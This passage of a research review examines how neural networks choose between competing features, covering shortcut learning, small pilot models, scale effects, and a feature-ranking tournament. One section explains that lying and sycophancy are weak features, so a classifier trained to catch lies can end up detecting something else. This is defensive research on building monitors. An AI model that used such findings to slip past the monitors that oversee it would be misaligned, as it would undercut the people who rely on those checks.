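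Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, examined this kind of trace when features did not compete. They trained a network to predict two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

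To separate learning order from difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs, since a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference.

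A feature learned first can end up less dominant than one learned later. Two types of image classifier learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour dominated the final representation in plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, which have connections that carry information past some of their layers. In some networks trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units, the easy feature was dominant early but the hard one was slightly ahead by the end.

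None of this measures reliance, because each feature had its own output and the network needed both.

### When a later rule replaces the first

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports reversals on a task whose examples all fit both rules. The factor 4a(1 − a) seems to rule out such reversals, because it is zero when the spurious feature always agrees with the label.

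The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). Both rules turn "the dog can chase the cat that can swim" into "can the dog chase the cat that can swim?" They differ on "the dog that can't swim can run", where the linear rule wrongly moves "can't". The researchers kept such sentences out of training and used them as the conflict test.

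The models soon became almost perfect on ordinary test sentences, but at that point their average accuracy on the conflict test was below 40%. With much longer training, up to 300,000 steps, it reached about 80%. A developer who stopped early would therefore get a different rule from one who kept going, though ordinary accuracy would hardly differ. Among models with 2 to 10 layers, trained with ten seeds at each depth, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule only at intermediate depths.

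Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the change to some of the statements that the model had to repeat during training. These statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here", so the model had to track the sentence's structure to predict the verb. When Qin and colleagues removed them, none of the models trained from 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the repeated statements were of this kind, the models strongly favoured that rule.

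They found a similar effect when models had to change verbs from the past to the present tense. When only 5% of training sentences had an interrupting clause, most training runs did worse than chance on conflict sentences of the simpler type. When the share rose to 50%, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on both types. The training examples never directly contradicted the linear rule, but they made the hierarchical rule more useful.

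A forecast based only on label correlations would miss this influence. In the code example, a developer might also train the model on another task that requires recognizing code in every language. That could shift the classifier toward code even if every labelled example still fit both rules. The forecaster therefore needs to consider the whole training mixture.

Qin and colleagues also found that some runs never settled. They measured instability as the average change in conflict accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 80%, this score is 0.6. A single checkpoint from an unstable run could therefore suggest that the model relies on either rule. Stable runs followed one rule throughout and ended near 0% or 100%. When about 10% of examples in the mixture favoured the linear rule, some stable seeds ended near 0% and others near 100%.

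Models also needed varied sentence structures to learn a stable rule. With few structures, they memorized particular patterns instead of learning either rule, and with intermediate variety, training runs were unstable. These models started from random weights and had a vocabulary of only 72 words. The results don't show how often a pretrained language model reverses its preference during fine-tuning, or whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

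Changing the data partway through training can also shift a model's preference toward the shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how reliably texture predicted the label early in the training of image classifiers. Making texture unreliable early on reduced or delayed the shortcut, but later fine-tuning on images where texture was a strong cue could quickly undo this benefit. An early measurement of the model's preference therefore holds only while the data stay similar.

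Because a model's preference for a feature can change, the trend over several checkpoints may be more informative than the first measurement. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, used a logistic regression on measurements from the training distribution alone to predict lasting failures on shifted data before they appeared. Summaries of how these measurements had changed over time predicted failures much better than their current values did, and training time alone gave no clear signal. Changes in confidence and entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) remained informative when Monin applied the predictor, without retraining it, to another type of network. This was a controlled experiment, and the predictor forecasts failure but does not identify the feature responsible.

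## Do small pilot models adopt the same shortcuts as large ones?

Researchers can use small models in two ways to predict which features a large model will prefer before they train it. Some train a model too weak to learn the intended task and treat whatever it can solve as a suspected shortcut. This is useful because the weak model can't learn everything the large one can. Others train a small version of the planned model, give it a conflict test, and expect the large model to rely on the same features, which is useful only if the two models behave alike.

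### Weak models as shortcut detectors

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, assume that a hard problem is unlikely to have a very simple solution, so they suspect a shortcut if a weak model does nearly as well as a strong one. They tested this by adding shortcuts to two image datasets. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit indicated its class. In the other, each of 200 classes of photograph had its own texture. The weak model for the digits was a regression with no hidden layer, and the strong one was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier.

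| Images used for training and testing | Weak model | Strong model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 |
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 |
| Plain photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% | 32.9 |
| Textured photographs | 70.1% | 88.0% | 17.9 |

The shortcut narrowed the gap between the regression and ResNet-56 in both datasets. It also did serious damage, since the ResNet-56 trained on coloured digits classified only 38.4% of plain digits correctly. But a developer usually has only data that contains the shortcut, so they can't measure how much it narrowed the gap. The regression also came within 9 points of ResNet-56 on the plain digits, so a small gap may just mean the task is easy.

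A weak model can also identify which individual examples contain a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and added a three-pixel line to 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer and gave each image the weight 1 − p, where p was the network's probability for the correct label. From these weights alone, they could tell whether an image had the line 91.5% of the time, averaged over 45 pairs of classes. Weights from a full-size network gave 70.0%, which is no better than assuming that no image has a line. The full-size network could probably fit both kinds of image, so its confidence did not distinguish them.

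A model can also be weak because it has had little training data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) made such a model by fine-tuning BERT on 2,000 of the 392,000 examples in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. They chose this approach after a test in which they added a number to 30% of the examples, usually the number that stood for the correct label. Early in training, BERT answered almost every test example correctly when the number matched the label and almost every one incorrectly when it didn't.

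They also trained ten of these detectors with different seeds and samples. The detectors were 79–85% accurate on examples that a simple model could solve from shared words, compared with 56–59% on the rest. One run performed no better than chance, which is easy to notice and correct by drawing another sample.

### How closely do weak and strong models agree?

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) examined what a weak language model gets wrong. They fine-tuned TinyBERT (4 million parameters) on the same MNLI examples as BERT-base (110 million), then sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident but wrong.

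In 43% of TinyBERT's confident errors, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". In another 43%, it had predicted that the first sentence implied the second, and the two shared at least five words. So 86% of the confident errors fit one of two shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in such datasets. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all examples that contain negations or many shared words. Sanh and colleagues also did not compare these errors one by one with BERT-base's.

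A conflict test on shared words gives a more direct comparison. The table shows the average accuracy over six runs.

| Model | Ordinary test | Shared words suggest the right answer | Shared words suggest the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |

TinyBERT followed the shared words on 99.6% of the conflicting pairs, and BERT-base did so on 73.3%. Using TinyBERT as a pilot would therefore have revealed the right shortcut but overestimated how much BERT-base relied on it. On examples that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone, TinyBERT also lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and BERT-base lost 8.

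Utama and colleagues provide further evidence by combining their detector's predictions with BERT's during training, so that BERT gained little from examples the detector could already solve. This raised accuracy on the shared-word test from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% when researchers set the method to target shared words. The detector therefore seems to have found many of the examples that had taught BERT this shortcut, even though researchers had not specified the shortcut in advance.

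### When the easy feature is the right one

The same training lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples from 84.5% to 80.7%, so some of what the detector had learned was evidently useful. Performance fell further when Utama and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether two questions were duplicates, with the F-score on duplicates in the ordinary test set dropping from 87.9 to 77.4. Shared words are real evidence that two questions are duplicates, although relying on them can also lead to errors. On a harder test set, where many non-duplicates share most of their words, the F-score on non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4.

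The problem gets worse as the detector gets stronger. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a detector of 41 million parameters and trained BERT-base to correct its mistakes. BERT-base then got 97% of the conflicting pairs right, but only 3% of the pairs where shared words suggested the correct answer, and 28% of ordinary examples. The stronger detector had learned much of the real task, so BERT-base got little training signal to learn it too. Dagaev and colleagues saw a milder version of this with easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, where their method helped less. They offer no procedure for choosing a detector of the right strength.

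*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) assumes that easy features are spurious. The method trains a network with no hidden layer on tabular data and removes any feature whose weight is more than twice the average, ignoring signs. In census data used to predict whether a person has a high income, capital gains had a weight of 23.63, and the threshold was 8.71. Rodriguez-Alvarez calls this feature a data leak and removes it before training the main network. But capital gains are money a person has made, so a bank might have good reason to use them. The weight shows that the feature is easy to use, and it would be just as large if the model were meant to use the feature.

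This objection matters less for forecasting than for removing shortcuts. A forecaster wants to know which features the model will rely on, and a weak model can help identify them even when they turn out to be legitimate. But it will miss any spurious feature too complex for it to learn.

### When more pretraining reverses the preference

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, show how a pilot run can mislead a forecaster. They pretrained RoBERTa language models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three for each amount, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

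They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes. In each of 20 tasks, the labels fit both a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The conflict test used sentences that had only one of the two features, some with the linguistic feature and some with the surface one. Its score runs from −1, if every answer follows the surface feature, to +1, if every answer follows the linguistic one.

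Without counter-evidence, only RoBERTa-base often relied on the linguistic feature, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counter-evidence.

| Words of pretraining | Counter-evidence at which models switched to the linguistic feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete even at 1% |
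| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way at 0% |

A developer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from one of the smaller models. With 0.3% counter-evidence, a pilot pretrained on 100 million words would usually follow the surface feature, but the model pretrained on a billion words would usually follow the linguistic one.

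Measuring decodability would not have revealed this difference. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature separately, most models learned it almost perfectly, including many with little pretraining. The exceptions were two linguistic features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. Pretraining therefore changed which features the models relied on long after they could represent most of them.

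Some preferences were more stable. Most models relied on the linguistic feature rather than sentence length even without counter-evidence, while capitalization competed strongly with the linguistic feature. A pilot run's results could therefore transfer well to a larger model for one pair of features and badly for another. A study of 37 features, described in the next section, also found similar feature rankings across models of different sizes.

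Warstadt and colleagues used smaller models for the smaller corpora, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model. The comparison at the largest scale also relies on a single public model, which was pretrained on a different mix of text.

### When larger networks rely more on the spurious feature

In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, scale made models more likely to rely on the target feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the opposite in image classifiers trained with reweighting. This method gives more weight to examples from rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, so that each combination of label and spurious feature counts equally.

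With this weighting, the narrowest network for CelebA had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a network has to memorize. In one simulation they used 3,000 training examples, 300 of which were conflicting, and made the target feature much noisier than the spurious one. Because of the noise, a simple rule based on the target would misclassify about 480 examples (16%), while one based on the spurious feature would misclassify only the 300 conflicting ones. A large network can memorize the exceptions to either rule, and the spurious rule leaves it fewer to memorize. A small network can't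 memorize them, and errors on the conflicting examples add more to its training loss because those examples are given extra weight, so it uses the target.

The effect disappeared when half the examples conflicted with the spurious rule, giving it 1,500 exceptions. The larger models then did better on the worst group.

A small pilot run with this weighting would therefore be falsely reassuring. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size (above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds), so a small pilot would have revealed the same problem as a large model.

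Later studies of ordinary training also found little sign that size makes shortcuts worse. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), larger models matched or beat smaller ones on the worst group, and larger pretrained models improved on both Waterbirds and MNLI. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MNLI but did not change the gap between the two accuracies.

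*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) compared reward models, which score other models' answers, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These reward models judge answers about images and can take a shortcut by using only the text or only the image. The largest was the most accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some data from a new source. For this kind of shortcut, a pilot with 2 billion parameters would have revealed the problem.

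### What small runs say about training data

Developers already use small runs to choose training data for large models, a practice that *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) re-examines. The strongest relevant evidence comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), in which researchers trained a language model with 57 million parameters and another with 760 million on each of several datasets. The smaller model used 175 times less computation. Datasets that gave the small model a low loss on a test tended to give the large model a low loss on it too, though the strength of the correlation depended on the test and the small model's size.

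This is encouraging for choosing between datasets, but it doesn't show which feature a model will learn from a given dataset, because both rules on the grid of code and prose give the same ordinary loss. A low loss can even be a sign that the model relies on the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression model, such reliance can improve predictions on data from the same source as the training set.

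A forecaster could adapt the method by measuring the loss on Spanish prose and English code instead. *Small-to-Large Generalization* used standard language benchmarks and samples of pretraining text as its tests, so it is not yet known whether the correlation holds for conflict tests.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that both models rank the datasets in the same order. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, more counter-evidence moved small and large models in the same direction, but the amount needed to make them switch differed.

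*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes two assumptions behind forecasts from small models. The simpler one is that an effect is the same at every scale. The other is that it changes predictably with scale, just as the best learning rate falls as models grow. Under the second assumption, researchers can train several small models and extend the trend, but they need a larger run to check that it continues. The paper also notes that most known scaling laws predict pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with scale. Conflict-test results may be less regular, and some surprising effects of fine-tuning do not appear in small models at all.

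### How much the random seed matters

Even a pilot run of the same size as the main one may give a different result, as happened with the 100 copies of BERT. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many models that fit the data equally well, and that the random seed affects which one it produces.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. They fell into two groups, one that made some use of sentence structure and one that treated each sentence as little more than a collection of words. The groups lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A forecast here should give the probability of each outcome. If 70% of seeds lead to the shortcut, even a forecaster who knows this and always predicts the shortcut will be wrong about 30% of the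 time.

A small pilot may also misrepresent how much a large model's results depend on the seed. In Sanh and colleagues' conflict test, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.26 points for TinyBERT and 6.15 for BERT-base. TinyBERT looked consistent because it almost always took the shortcut. Larger models can also vary more on ordinary tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After the researchers removed the noise from the limited test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08.

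Larger models can be more consistent across random seeds in pretraining than smaller ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged. Larger models' predictions converged again later in training, but smaller models' predictions did not. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training usually followed a similar course across sizes and seeds, with a few outliers. Neither result concerns competing features, but a forecaster with only one pilot run can't tell whether it is an outlier.

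Averaging several pilot runs reduces the noise from their seeds. If the average of k independent pilot runs serves as the forecast for one large run, the expected squared error is

b² + σ_small²/k + σ_large²

where b is the difference between the true averages of the small and large models, and the σ terms are the standard deviations between seeds. Suppose a forecaster had used six runs of TinyBERT to predict BERT-base's accuracy on the conflicting pairs. Sanh and colleagues' averages differ by 26.3 points, so the three terms are about 692, 0.01 and 38, and the typical error is 27 points. A forecaster who knew BERT-base's true average would have a typical error of about 6. Training more copies of TinyBERT would hardly help, because nearly all the error comes from the difference in scale. A run at an intermediate size would be more useful, since it could show whether reliance on the shortcut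 is already falling.

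## What happens when many features are set against one another?

A pilot run can show which of two features wins, but a developer with 37 candidate features has 666 pairs to test. Ranking the features in a single list would save most of that work. If language beats code and code beats hedging, the developer could predict that language beats hedging without a pilot run on that pair. This works only if the results for different pairs fit a consistent order.

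### A ranking of image cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted which of three labels was correct. The test set contained every combination of the four cues, and the researchers scored the same answers four times, each time counting the label predicted by a different cue as correct. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

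The models relied most on colour, followed by scale, shape and orientation. Colour scored close to 100% in a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, although the ResNet-20 was less extreme and also made some use of the other cues. When the researchers removed colour from the set of predictive cues, scale came first and the rest kept their order.

On photographs of faces, ethnicity ranked first, gender second and age third for all three types of network. But no cue came close to explaining the networks' near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, so they were probably also using something that nobody had listed, which a ranking of the listed cues can't reveal to a developer.

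The researchers also measured each cue's complexity as the size of the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn its labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the networks' preferences exactly, and a forecaster could measure it before the main run. But a random order of four cues would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The researchers also measured how far they could move the weights of a network that followed one cue before further training led it to another, and this measure put shape ahead of scale.

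### Rankings from ambiguous prompts

Language models can also pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied two versions of GPT-3, the base model and one trained further to follow instructions. They prompted each version with 16 labelled examples that fit two rules equally well, then tested it on 1,200 examples where the rules disagreed.

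In each task, the feature the dataset was built to test competed with several rivals. The table shows how often the models followed the rival when judging whether one sentence implies another.

| Rival to implication | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (such as government or fiction) | 88.5% | 34.1% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
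| Negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model's order of preference was therefore source, shared words, length, implication and negation, with length and implication almost tied. The instruction-tuned model put implication first. The two models differed in the same way on question answering, but neither had a clear preference when judging whether comments were toxic. No experiment set the four features other than implication against one another, so their relative order assumes that preferences are consistent.

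In reviews, both models relied on sentiment more than on any rival feature. Si and colleagues then replaced half the examples in the prompt with ones whose label matched the rival feature and not sentiment. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model's predictions matched the rival feature before and after this change.

| Rival to sentiment | Ambiguous examples | With counter-evidence |
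|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% |
| Particular words | 2.2% | 34.3% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Before the change, the model rarely favored any of the five rival features, and differences of about a percentage point between them could be noise. Yet the same evidence made the model switch almost completely to the type of review and had hardly any effect for punctuation. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may partly work by recognizing a familiar task instead of learning a new one. A forecaster can therefore infer little about how secure a preference is from a percentage near 0 or 100.

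### A tournament of 37 features

A 2026 study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared many more features and used a finer measure. The features ranged from surface properties, such as text written entirely in capital letters, to style, subject matter and honesty. A program inserted some of them, such as a single use of the word "walnut". The example of Spanish code and English prose comes from this study.

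The researchers could build a valid grid for 663 of the 666 pairs. They trained on each grid in both directions, for instance once on Spanish code and English prose and once on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every passage for both features separately. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so a model could not infer the label from the topic.

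In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B to answer "X" or "Y" after each passage. They also trained linear probes on the original model's activations, one using the average over all tokens in the passage and another using only the last token of the prompt.

An AI research system did much of the work, while people designed the experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, though the researchers made spot checks. They worry most about how the passages were generated. A feature might rank low because Claude Haiku expressed it weakly, not because Qwen had trouble using it.

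### One number per feature

If a classifier follows feature A with probability p on a conflicting text, its log-odds towards A are

ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds, measured in nats, are positive when the classifier follows feature A and negative when it follows feature B. They keep growing as the classifier becomes more confident, whereas percentages level off near 100%. A probability of 90% is 2.2 nats, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9.

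The margin D(A, B) is the average log-odds towards A across the two conflict cells. Suppose a classifier follows language with a probability of 97% on Spanish prose and 90% on English code. The log-odds are 3.5 and 2.2, so D(language, code) is about 2.8.

The study found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicts these margins well:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The researchers chose the strengths that minimized the squared error over all measured margins. The table shows a small example with invented margins.

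| Contest | Measured margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Language against code | 6 | 5.3 |
| Code against lying | 4 | 3.3 |
| Language against lying | 8 | 8.7 |

The fitted strengths are 4.7 for language, −0.7 for code and −4.0 for lying. Only the differences matter, so adding the same number to every strength would change nothing. The fit isn't perfect because the third margin would have to equal the sum of the first two, but it is 8 and they add up to 10.

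The researchers tested how well the strengths predict margins by leaving out one pair at a time, refitting the strengths on the remaining pairs and predicting the margin of the omitted pair. R² is the share of the variation in the margins that the predictions account for.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| R² | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| A beats C, when A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

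If the winners were random, the figure in the last row would be about 50%. Simple properties of the text predicted winners much less accurately. Length was right for 53% of pairs, and topic and paragraph layout for 50%. A predictor based on which words occurred was right for 67%. The researchers attribute this to features, such as language, that change the vocabulary.

These results are stronger evidence than a correlation found afterwards, because the fit never included the pair it had to predict. But both features in that pair had already competed against about 35 others. The test shows that a forecaster can fill gaps in a table of results, but it didn't cover features that had never competed. To rate a new feature this way, the forecaster has to run it against at least one rated feature, and preferably several to average out the noise. This requires pilot runs, but far fewer than testing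 every pair, since 36 contests are in principle enough to connect 37 features.

### Strong and weak features

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (as in "l33t"), were among the strongest features. Both change nearly every word. The weakest features included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and the writer's references to being an AI.

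A developer who trains a monitor to catch lies could therefore easily get a detector for something else. In one contest, the training passages were either emotional and false or neutral and true. The researchers then tested the classifier on a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier grouped it with the neutral training passages with a probability of 99.6% (log-odds of 5.6 nats).

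That passage was part of a test of whether a weak feature wins when it is made more intense. The researchers rewrote passages for 33 features to exaggerate the losing feature. This moved the average fine-tuning margin by 3.7 nats but the average probe margin by only 0.22. It reversed 58% of the nearly tied fine-tuning contests, but not the decisive ones, and it reversed one of the 663 probe contests. Lying therefore probably doesn't rank low only because the lies were too subtle.

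### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

To rate an untested feature without any contests, a forecaster needs an indicator, and the study used the activation difference. For each feature, the researchers averaged the model's activations over passages with each of the feature's two values, then subtracted one average from the other. The passages came equally from all four cells of the grid, so the other feature cancelled out.

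For a linear probe, a short derivation shows why this should work. Let d_A and d_B be the activation differences for two features, and let m be the average over the whole grid. If the effects of the features simply add up, the four cells have the averages

m ± ½d_A ± ½d_B

In training, the two features always agree. One class has the average m + ½d_A + ½d_B and the other has m − ½d_A − ½d_B. A simple linear probe scores a text by how far it lies along the line between these averages, which has the direction

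w = d_A + d_B

In a conflict cell where A points to the first class and B to the second, the average is m + ½d_A − ½d_B. Measured from the midpoint m, its score is

½(d_A − d_B)·(d_A + d_B) = ½(‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²)

The terms that contain both features cancel. The score is positive if A has the larger activation difference, so the probe predicts the class that A indicates. In the other conflict cell, the signs are reversed and the probe again predicts A's class. This has the same form as the equation for feature strength, with s(A) proportional to ½‖d_A‖².

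Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the difference is (3, 1) for language and (1, −2) for code. The squared lengths are 10 and 5, so the score should be half their difference, 2.5, in favour of language. We can check this by computing the score directly. The direction w is the sum of the two differences, (4, −1), and Spanish prose lies at ½(3, 1) − ½(1, −2) = (1, 1.5) from the midpoint. The score is therefore 4 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5, which puts Spanish prose in the class "code".

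This also explains how a probe can rely more on one of two perfectly decodable features, since the activation difference can keep growing after a feature becomes perfectly decodable. For a feature whose two values are equally common, ½‖d_A‖² is twice the activation variance that the feature explains. The measure is therefore close to the variance shares that Li and colleagues computed on the raw input.

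The derivation is exact for a classifier that assigns each text to the class with the nearest average, but only approximate for the study's probes, which were logistic regressions with a strong penalty on large weights. The effects of real features also aren't purely additive. In the experiments, probe strength rose with the activation difference, but along a slight curve.

### An indicator for fine-tuning

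The derivation does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the activations themselves. Across 37 features, the activation difference averaged over the passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuned strength (approximate 95% interval 0.4 to 0.8). The correlation was 0.85 (0.7 to 0.9) when the difference was measured at the last token before the answer.

The planted marks fit worst. A single "walnut" changes the average activation over a passage very little, yet fine-tuned models used such marks much more than their activation differences suggested. The researchers could not establish why, but they think a fine-tuned model may attend to the mark directly from the position where it answers, which would also explain why measuring there works better.

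How well an indicator performs depends on which features are tested. In an earlier round with 21 features, feature strengths measured by probing and by fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.63 with the full list of 37, because the two methods disagreed most about the newer features, which included planted marks and safety-related behaviours. A forecaster who trusted probes after the first round would have been overconfident about the newer features.

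The results also depend on the layer. Language was strong in the early layers, weak in the middle and strongest near the end. The feature for whether a passage argued for a position showed the opposite pattern. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer.

The correlation of 0.85 is promising because measuring activations requires no training. However, the researchers found it afterwards, on the features and model they had already studied. The study did not report a fair test, which would calibrate the indicator on some of the features and then use it to predict every contest involving the others.

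### Transfer to other models and training methods

The researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four other models. The table shows the rank correlation with the strengths from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.98–0.99 |

This is more encouraging for someone using a small model as a pilot than Warstadt and colleagues' results, where the winning feature often changed with more pretraining. Even Qwen3-32B, 19 times larger than the pilot, had a similar ranking after fine-tuning. But its ranking was the least similar of the four, and all these models had far more pretraining than Warstadt and colleagues' smaller ones.

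A high overall correlation can also hide changes in a few important features. When the researchers retested the safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, all of them were stronger under fine-tuning than they had been on the small model. Harmful advice gained a lot and became more competitive, while the others, including lying, gained less and mostly stayed weak. The probes changed less. A pilot on the small model would have underestimated how readily the larger one learns to recognize harmful advice.

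The ranking also held in other kinds of training. When the researchers put the task in a chat format, the same feature won in 91 of 100 contests. They also trained reward models on pairs of answers in which the better answer always had a certain style. The reward models learned to favor the same styles that had won in classification.

In further tests, the model learned to behave differently on the two classes, for example by being cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. The researchers then checked which feature triggered the behaviour on texts where the features conflicted. They scored agreement with the classifier's choice from −1 to +1, where 0.80 means that the behaviour followed the feature the classifier chose about 90% of the time. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0.81, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 0.80.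 Learned refusals scored 0.83, expressions of caution 0.60 and disclosures 0.56. The researchers used only feature pairs with a clear winner, which makes agreement easier.

The type of training can still matter in other settings. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and a related method, KTO, on data where the spurious correlation was 10% or 90%. The preference methods could be more robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. This does not contradict the other study, because it measured how well the models did the task, not which of two perfectly matched features they followed. The training method could have no effect on which feature the model follows when the data contain no conflicting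 examples, but still affect how well the model uses such examples when there are a few.

The Redwood study left reinforcement learning for future work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during this kind of training.

### Changing the winner

Strengths help predict which feature will win, and they also indicate how hard it will be to change the result. In one test, the researchers trained on three cells of the grid instead of two. For code and language, this could mean adding Spanish prose with the label "prose" and holding back only English code. The extra cell moved nearly every pair towards the weaker feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and in 69% of cases the classifier then got the fourth cell right. The classifier regularly failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats.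 Most of these failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours. The extra cell also had very little effect against leetspeak.

With smaller amounts of counter-evidence, the number of conflicting examples mattered rather than their share of the data. This roughly fits the calculation based on Marty and colleagues' theory, in which the required number of conflicting examples changed much less with training set size than the required share did.

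The wording of the prompt can also change the result. When the prompt named the feature that the classifier should use, fine-tuning moved towards that feature in most of the 1,326 conditions, including most of those where it had been losing. At 27 billion parameters, this worked even for lying. Probe results hardly changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that instructions moved the instruction-tuned GPT-3 towards a rival feature by an average of 24 percentage points but did not help the base model. A feature's strength measured with a neutral prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will learn when the developer's prompt describes the task.

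### Where a single ranking fails

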